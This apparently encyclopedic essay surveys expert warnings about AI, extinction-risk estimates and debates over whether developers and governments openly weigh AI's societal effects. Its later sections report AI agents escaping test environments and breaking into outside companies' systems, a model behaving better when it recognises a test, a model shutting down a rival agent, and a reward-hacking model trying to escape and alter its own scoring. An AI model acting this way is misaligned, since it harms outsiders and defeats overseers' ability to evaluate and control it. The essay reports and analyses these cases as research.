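# Expert warnings about AI, and whether companies and governments openly weigh its effects on society

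## What it means to weigh AI's effects openly, and who has given the warnings

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make machines do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as using language, writing software or doing research. Warnings about where it may lead are roughly as old as the field. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, as Veiga recounts in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Since at least 2014 prominent scientists, and more recently many of the people who build the most powerful systems, have also objected that companies are pressing ahead while nobody publicly weighs how those systems will affect everyone else. Whether the objection is fair depends on what counts as weighing the effects publicly, and on what the people who gave the warnings asked for.

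### The complaint of 2014

On 1 May 2014 a British newspaper, The Independent, brought the complaint to a wide public by printing *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, by Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge physicist; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook; and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman machine, was in cinemas, and the four men thought it would tempt people to dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

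They granted that AI could bring huge gains, including an end to war, disease and poverty. They then listed harms, starting with the nearest: weapons that choose and kill their own targets, an economy that produces both great wealth and great dislocation, and, further off, machines that redesign themselves until they outwit markets, researchers and political leaders. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can.

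Despite stakes that large, they found "little serious research" on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, four of which they named. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, nobody would just reply "call us when you get here", yet people were treating AI more or less that way.

The comparison with an alien arrival shows that advance notice is a reason to prepare, even for people who know neither the date nor the visitors' intentions. But it obscures the fact that AI, unlike aliens, arrives because particular companies decide to build it. Those companies could decide otherwise, or a government could decide for them. So the question of who gets to decide whether to go ahead, and how fast, comes before the question of how to prepare.

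Hawking and his co-authors thought too little research was being done, and their request was mild: "All of us should ask ourselves what we can do now". The demand for a public say came later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, one of the four non-profits Hawking's group had named, includes the line "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Two years later, the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made "strong public buy-in" a condition for developing superintelligence at all.

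### Three tests, and a drug that has to pass them

No law or institution defines what it means to weigh AI's effects openly. A workable standard is that the relevant facts are public, people outside the company have a say, and the result can change the decision.

The approval of new drugs is an example of weighing a product's effects openly. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug must first test it on people in a series of trials and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator. The agency's own reviewers examine the data. For a contested drug, the FDA can also call a committee of outside experts, which usually meets in public, hears from patients and critics, and votes. The agency then decides, and the company may not sell the drug without its approval.

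Even the FDA's system passes the three tests imperfectly. Much of the raw data stays confidential, and the agency does not have to follow its advisers' vote. In November 2020 the advisers voted against treating the trial evidence as proof that Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked, and the FDA approved it the following June anyway. The FDA still weighed the drug openly, because anyone could see the main evidence, outsiders argued over it, and the agency could realistically have refused approval. The tests concern how people reach a decision, so a process that passes all three can still end in a bad decision, or in going ahead despite the warnings.

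The comparison is also rough because a drug acts mainly on the patient who takes it, and a trial can measure that. "Effects on society" here means AI's effects on people other than the user and the company, including effects on their jobs, privacy and security, and the loss of human control over AI. A trial on a few thousand volunteers would miss most of these. Weighing AI would therefore need other kinds of evidence, but the same three tests would apply. A company can pass one test and fail another, for example by publishing everything it knows but consulting nobody, or by consulting widely only after it has fixed the launch date.

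### The vocabulary of the dispute

The companies discussed here are developers, which train the general-purpose AI models that other firms build products on. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta come up most often. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these models at a given time.

AI developers publish two kinds of document about the dangers of their models. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's policies, for instance, have a top tier named "critical". According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the company has pledged to pause development at that level until it can build better controls. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports tests of its abilities and risks. The developer writes both documents, whereas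 the FDA's reviewers write their own assessment of a drug.

Three more terms describe what the warnings are about. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend, and Nolan notes that a failure may not show until the system has more autonomy or ability. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their own successors. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that Irving Good had this idea in 1965. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

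The central fear is that a misaligned system building its successor may pass on the fault faster than anyone can check. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan it would be "insane" to hand the work of building AI over entirely to a system that is not clearly aligned.

### Who has warned, and of what

A warning is a public statement by someone with technical knowledge of AI that it may cause serious harm. Individuals gave the early warnings. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener started from checkers programs that, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the people who had written them, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

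Wiener worried that a machine may finish its task long before its makers understand how it went about it, so they may have the power to stop it and still not know that they should. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that human understanding of machines has to develop in step with their performance.

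In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried more about technologies that can copy themselves. He argued that a bomb goes off only once, but a robot, engineered organism or microscopic machine that can copy itself can become many. Nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies would need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Dixon (2000), in *Our Technological Future*, summed up the article as challenging technologists to consider the moral issues of their work. Joy went further and argued for giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

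From 2015, expert warnings about AI usually took the form of a short text with a long list of signatories. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the first of these, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The founders of DeepMind signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory. The text mentions "potential pitfalls" without specifying any, which helps explain why so many people could sign it.

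Later texts named specific harms. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which proposes international prohibitions, lists engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children as risks. Its signers include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Many economists signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), including, according to Lichtenberg (2026), the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The signers foresaw a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in a far shorter time. The risks they listed included what Forbes (2026) quotes as "large-scale job displacement", and the opportunities included major gains in living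 standards.

Two weeks later, on 28 July 2026, employees of the developers published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, which did not commit them to any action. The argument had reached an even wider public by September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risks.

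Signature totals are weak evidence. The Future of Life Institute gives two for its superintelligence statement, 71,390 on the statement's own page and 134,015 in its list of open letters, and neither shows how many signers know anything about AI. The staff letter is more informative because its signers work at AI companies. On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google; 267 of the signers were anonymous. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces estimates from the evening of publication that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signers are a small minority, but they include several company founders and chief scientists.

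The main warnings, in order of date:

| Date | Warning | Who signed | Harm named | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 1960 | Wiener, in *Science* | Norbert Wiener | Machines that act faster than people can understand or stop | Understanding that keeps pace with performance |
| April 2000 | Joy, in *Wired* | Bill Joy | Self-copying robots, organisms and tiny machines | Moral reflection; an end to the most dangerous research |
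| 1 May 2014 | Hawking and colleagues | The four authors | Autonomous weapons, economic dislocation, loss of control | Serious research and preparation |
| 11 January 2015 | Research letter, Future of Life Institute | Over 70 researchers at first; 11,251 people by 2026 | Unspecified "pitfalls" | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak; 31,810 in all | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation | A six-month halt to training anything stronger than GPT-4 |
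| May 2023 | One-sentence statement, Center for AI Safety | Over 350, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei | Human extinction | That reducing the risk be a "global priority" |
| 22 September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Over 200 people and 70 organisations at launch | Pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment, loss of control | An enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 |
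| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence statement, Future of Life Institute | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and many thousands more | Economic obsolescence, lost liberties, extinction | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| 13 July 2026 | "We Must Act Now", Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Over 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates | Job displacement at great speed | Research, and new "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" |
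| 28 July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Over 1,200 developers' employees within a day | Automated AI research that outruns human control | US support for tools that could slow development |

### How the request changes what "ignored" means

Responses to a warning fall into four levels. A company or government can publicly acknowledge that the risk is real, study it, or make a voluntary commitment, which is a promise no authority can enforce. A government can also adopt a binding rule, which is a law or order that an authority can enforce against a company even if the company changes its mind.

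Which grade is enough depends on what the warning asked for. The signers of the 2015 letter wanted research, so a developer that pays for safety research while it trains ever larger models has given them what they asked for. The same conduct does not meet the request of the March 2023 letter, whose signers wanted every leading developer to stop training publicly and verifiably, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. They also asked for new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm. One could fairly say, from the same facts, that the world heeded the first letter and ignored the second.

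A call for law shifts the burden again, this time to governments. The people behind the red lines asked states for an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms", so no developer can satisfy them through promises or be said to have ignored them. The organisers left the exact prohibitions to negotiators but gave examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 is the hardest warning to hold anyone to, because it sets no threshold for a "global priority". Almost any official can claim to have met it, and no critic can prove otherwise. The Center for AI Safety, which published it, said it wanted to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts take the worst risks seriously, which amounts to little more than a request for acknowledgement.

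"Pacing the Frontier" calls for the means to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown, so a government could grant the whole request while development sped up. Zvi, who supports the letter, thinks so many people could sign it because they did not have to agree on whether it was time to act.

Ignoring a request also differs from refusing it. A government refuses a pause if it takes evidence in public, hears the scientists who want one, and concludes that a pause would do more harm than good. The signers may be just as unhappy with that government as with one that never takes up the question, but the complaint about a missing public weighing applies only to the latter. A binding rule, the highest of the four grades, can also fail the tests of public facts and an outside say, as when officials draft an order behind closed doors and then enforce it against a developer.

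## The view that AI is being built without public weighing of its effects

The people who make this complaint most forcefully disagree about which effects companies and governments are neglecting. Some fear a catastrophe that could kill everyone or end human control over the future. Others care most about what AI companies already do to workers, artists and migrants, and many of them think talk of extinction distracts from this.

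### The argument from consent

Those who fear catastrophe rely on an argument about consent, and its fullest recent version is *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, of 23 September 2026. Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, was speaking at the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

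1. If an advanced AI system escaped human control, or terrorists got hold of it, it could harm people everywhere, including people who had never used it.
2. A few private companies decide whether to build the next, more powerful system.
3. Some of the people who build these systems put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more.
4. No public procedure obliges a company to answer that estimate before it trains its next model.
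5. Makers of aircraft and medicines, by contrast, must show that a product is safe before they sell it.

A handful of companies are therefore exposing everyone to a risk that nobody outside them has accepted. Bengio concludes that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". He wants developers to be required to hold a licence, carry liability insurance, and show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it and again before they deploy it.

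The heads of the companies concede much of this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the same meeting that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had gone further in July, describing AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He said that regulators test every toy, but AI reached children before anyone had asked what it would do to them.

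A volunteer can leave a drug trial, but nobody can opt out of the effects of an AI system that its makers no longer control. The argument therefore has to be about consent from the public as a whole. The superintelligence statement of October 2025, which Bengio and Stuart Russell both signed, tries to say what that would require. Its two conditions for lifting a ban are scientific consensus on safety and control and strong public buy-in. The first could be met without the second, since scientists might agree that a system was controllable while the public still rejected it because of the jobs it would destroy.

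The signers did not say who would judge either condition, or how much agreement would be enough. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes an accompanying poll released by the Future of Life Institute. In it, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from this that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because a person can want regulation and still want their own country to develop it first.

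One objection is that nobody voted on electricity or the internet either. But societies could correct their mistakes with those technologies as they went along, whereas extinction would leave nobody to correct anything. An objection that is harder to answer is that a ban also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a patient who might have lived if AI had found a treatment sooner. Consent alone can't settle that dispute, since both building AI and refusing to build it affect people who had no say. The lack of consent is still a reason for a public body to make the choice, rather than one of the interested companies.

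The claim that no public procedure exists is less accurate than it was a year ago. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, though it did so after their release and through a one-off directive. Anthropic has also chosen to delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and will decide in January whether to wait longer, according to the Hindustan Times. The company itself judges whether it has waited long enough.

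### Where the 10 per cent comes from

The estimate that did most to spread the argument came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. In September 2026, he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. He was backing Jacob Coxon, a former colleague whose resignation post had drawn over 110 million views. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* makes clear that Hubinger was giving his own view, not the company's, and that he rates the risk from today's models as low.

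Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects similar figures from other prominent people, and a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, adds one from Google DeepMind. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording and results of one question. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results.

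| Who | Outcome | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | No date | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Human extinction | No date | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
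| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 1% / 5% / 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | The same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.08% / 1% / 2% |

These people are estimating different outcomes. Amodei's could fall well short of extinction, and the panel's would leave most of humanity alive. The panel's median expert, assuming rapid progress, gives that lesser catastrophe a 5 per cent chance by 2050, while Hubinger gives extinction a chance of more than 10 per cent within a decade. Some of the people building frontier models therefore put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but the typical expert does not.

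The results depend heavily on who answers. When organisers at Harvard asked people at a public event on AI risk a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, the average answer was 50.5 per cent. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, and so may be staff who volunteer an estimate online.

The wording of the question affected the 2023 survey's results less than critics suspected. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the surveyors tried four versions, and that the median answer was 5 per cent on three of them and 10 per cent on the other. Campaigners have still overstated the result. The Future of Life Institute says on its website that more than half of AI experts believe there is a one in ten chance that AI will cause our extinction, which at best one of the four versions supports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*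 (2025), a proposal to halt the race, cites a lower share, with 38 per cent of respondents giving at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at everything.

None of these numbers is a measurement, because forecasters of AI extinction have neither a record of past cases, as insurers have for car crashes, nor a tested theory, as astronomers have for an asteroid's path. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when a senior researcher says "10%", the public takes it for an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting such an event. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should set the numbers aside.

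There is some direct evidence that these estimates are weak. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate prediction, discussed threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Although the organisers rewarded good arguments, neither side changed the other's views much. If the estimates rested mainly on evidence that both sides could inspect, four months of discussion should have narrowed the gap.

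The sceptics' record isn't reassuring either, because the superforecasters, who worried less about AI than the specialists did, underestimated its progress more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the tournament's short-term questions, including how well AI would do on three standard tests. Specialists had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the scores AI reached, and superforecasters only 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. But predicting AI progress more accurately does not make the specialists right about whether AI will kill people.

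### What is left without the numbers

Much of the argument holds without the percentages. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil pointed out that someone who distrusts the forecasts also can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. *Big bang, low bar* takes its title from the general principle that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be to deserve serious attention.

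The FDA requires trials because nobody yet knows whether a new drug is safe, so the comparison with medicine doesn't depend on knowing the probability that AI will cause harm. On this reasoning, poor estimates of AI risk strengthen the case for making developers produce better evidence.

Bengio can point to events instead of forecasts to argue that AI belongs with drugs rather than with word processors, which nobody licenses. In July 2026 OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, and that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached outsiders' real systems during similar tests. A break-in is very far from extinction, but it is a small loss of control,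 and it harmed a company that had not agreed to the test. That alone would make mandatory incident reporting and outside testing worthwhile.

The case for a halt is much weaker without high estimates of the risk of extinction. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an investor in Anthropic, wants a global moratorium on training new models because he expects human extinction "in the next few years" if governments do nothing. Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand might reasonably prefer the medical discoveries that AI could bring. Russell describes the superintelligence statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is fair if regulators would accept indirect evidence, such as tests of a model's abilities and behavior. But nobody can run a trial to see whether a system causes extinction, so the demand would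 amount to a ban if regulators insisted on proof of safety.

### The harms already here

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the best-known reply to the pause letter of March 2023. They had criticised large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". In the reply, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), they accused the letter's signers of worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while ignoring what companies are doing now. They pointed to exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

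They blame the neglect partly on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do today. They also argue that talk of machines with minds of their own misplaces agency, because a system's builders are accountable for it.

They partly agree with the letter about who should decide. They repeat its line against delegating such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and add that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make them either. They want a say for gig workers, artists whose work companies have taken, migrants facing automated border surveillance, and workers traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce. They also want rules requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to be accountable for their products' output.

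The two groups of critics agree on more than their tone suggests. Gebru and her co-authors call the race to build larger systems a set of decisions driven by profit, and Bengio told the Security Council that the race results from the companies' own choices. Both want builders to have to show that their systems are safe. But Bengio wants independent experts to examine the evidence, while the DAIR authors want the people already affected by the systems to do so. Bengio also named concentrated power as one of his three global threats, which makes it harder to accuse him of ignoring it. The 2023 letter's signers, criticized for addressing no present harms, did ask for watermarks on synthetic media, a proposal the DAIR authors endorse.

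### Does fear of extinction crowd out other harms?

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making in Europe, published the most developed version of this charge. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts with the American tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and agreed to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives use a new tactic, shifting attention from present harms to enormous future ones that only they can claim to manage.

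Kayser-Bril's evidence is about politicians. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence warning about extinction, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. He writes that she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act a few months after that.

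The order of events is suggestive but doesn't establish the cause. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so officials would probably have discussed larger risks in 2023 than in 2016 whatever executives told them. Ordinary lobbying, or worry about Europe falling behind, could explain the retreat on the AI Act just as well. Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret plan is unlikely and supposes that executives just noticed which story worked.

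Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect ordinary people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Each person read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about harms such as bias and misinformation, five about its benefits, or nothing, as assigned. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

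People who read news about extinction from AI mostly did not rate its present harms lower than people who read nothing, which suggests that such news does not distract from those harms. In the first experiment, reading about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and the rating for present harms by 0.18. The third and largest experiment confirmed the rise in concern about catastrophe, but the effect on present harms disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

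In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same correction. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. Brief exposure to news about extinction probably does not make people care less about bias or lost jobs, or at least not by much.

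The experiments can't settle Kayser-Bril's argument, though. A participant can give every harm a nine, but a legislator who spends a month on one bill has a month less for others, and editors and research funders face the same limit. Hoes and Gilardi studied none of these groups, and they tested the effect of five items in one sitting, not years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

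There is less evidence about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, goes through each premise of the argument that discussing extinction distracts from AI's present harms. It calls the argument largely unsupported because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside discussion of extinction. This is evidence against a simple trade-off, but attention to present harms might have grown faster if politicians had heard less about extinction, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

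Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that the public responds more to threats to jobs, relationships and mental health than to extinction. The researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, and the alarm of September 2026, which came after their study, suggests that extinction can hold people's attention. But if their conclusion is usually right, extinction would be a poor subject for a company trying to distract the public from jobs, which complicates the charge.

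### Are the warnings advertising?

When company heads signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Critics suspect that a company that calls its product dangerous is also implying that it is powerful. In September 2026 many people read Hubinger's post that way because it came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

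Bengio told the Security Council that he understood the suspicion that such warnings are marketing, but that independent experts had documented and validated the dangerous behaviour. Hugging Face's account supports him, because a company that has been broken into has little reason to advertise the intruder's skill. Reuters also quotes current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who insist that their fears are sincere, but this is weaker evidence, since marketing would sound the same. Anthropic's plan to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks" is ambiguous too. Such a warning could put off buyers, but companies list all kinds of dangers in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

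A better test is whether the speaker asks for something against their own interests. Tallinn's moratorium would presumably hurt his investment in Anthropic. Bengio's licences, insurance and proof of safety would all cost developers money and slow their work. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, responded in 2023 to the charge that such warnings distract from present harms. He said it would be reckless to attend only to those harms and equally reckless to ignore them.

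Even if the companies are sincere, they may end up with rules that suit them, because a licence that only a rich company can afford protects the companies that already have one. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the greatest danger is unequal access to powerful AI, including the gap between a few companies and everyone else, and he defended openly available models as a remedy, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). His company hosts such models, so he has an interest as well. But the problem also arises for Bengio, who wants both strict licensing and less concentrated power. Strict licensing could easily keep power concentrated unless regulators design the licences with smaller developers in mind.

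## The view that developers already weigh the effects in public

The heads of the leading developers mostly accept the dangers that Bengio describes. They say they already examine those dangers in public by publishing what they test for and what they find, admitting that their products could do great harm, and asking governments for laws. They keep building because they think a company at the frontier has the knowledge and influence to make AI safer, and that less careful rivals would take the lead if it stopped alone. Anthropic has made this case at the greatest length, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed much of it.

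### What the documents contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, is a safety framework of 21 pages. At its centre is a table of abilities that would make a model far more dangerous. Beside each one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should have to show. In simplified form:

| Ability | What Anthropic plans to do | What every developer should have to show |
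|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Filter dangerous requests, exempt only trusted users, reward outsiders who get past the filters | Its models do not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts whom a team would need to devise new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to more uses and brief policymakers on specific threats | The same, even for well-funded groups or thieves who steal the model |
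| Sabotage by a misaligned model that people rely on heavily | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how it monitors them | Its models will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
| Doing the work of a top research team, above all in AI | Log and analyse all critical AI development, and strengthen security against the best-resourced attackers | Neither users, insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

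Anthropic would count the last threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also count the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. The framework deals only with catastrophes. Anthropic handles lesser harms through its rules for users and its research on social effects, so a reader wouldn't learn much about jobs or privacy from the framework.

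The framework also commits Anthropic to a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report covers all the models the company offers on a given date, and some that only its own staff use. Anthropic must also explain in it whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so of these documents it comes closest to a published weighing of the two.

The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) list eight claims about misalignment, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that known faults will probably do little harm. They also list ways the report could be wrong, for instance if models notice they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" in February to "low", as the Japanese site ITmedia reported in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026).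 In one experiment, several Claude agents competed for resources in a shared workspace, and the company's newest model, Mythos 5, shut down a rival agent.

A system card can contain equally awkward findings. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Anthropic and two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, found that the model often recognised a test and then behaved unusually well. It showed this openly about 13 per cent of the time. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved more in some cases, but still did at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that the model's deception rates were low partly because it noticed the tests.

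Developers also study how people use AI and how it affects them. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), published in October, draws on a company survey that asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Many wanted more time for life outside work. A survey of users can't show how AI affects people who don't use it, such as a translator whose clients have switched to a chatbot. The economists whom OpenAI lists as its research collaborators study AI's wider effects on work, firms and institutions. Some of them hold university posts and run their own projects, but OpenAI chooses them and its own economists support their work.

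### Knowledge and influence

Developers themselves have made many of the alarming statements about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that every frontier company should act as if the break-in at Hugging Face had been its own. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had already attributed its own models' intrusions partly to their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

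Amodei argues in the same essay that researchers can only learn to control powerful models by working on them. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong.

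One of Anthropic's experiments supports him. In reward hacking, a model in training finds a loophole that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that contained such loopholes. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), the model then tried, in simulations, to break out of its test environment, attack other companies' infrastructure and alter its own scoring. It had behaved much better before this training.

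An outsider could hardly have run that experiment, because it needed both an advanced model and the company's private training material, but a public laboratory with the same access could have. The experiment is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker argument that a private company needs to build the next model itself.

The claim about influence rests on what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices because staff and customers reward them. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He writes that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice.

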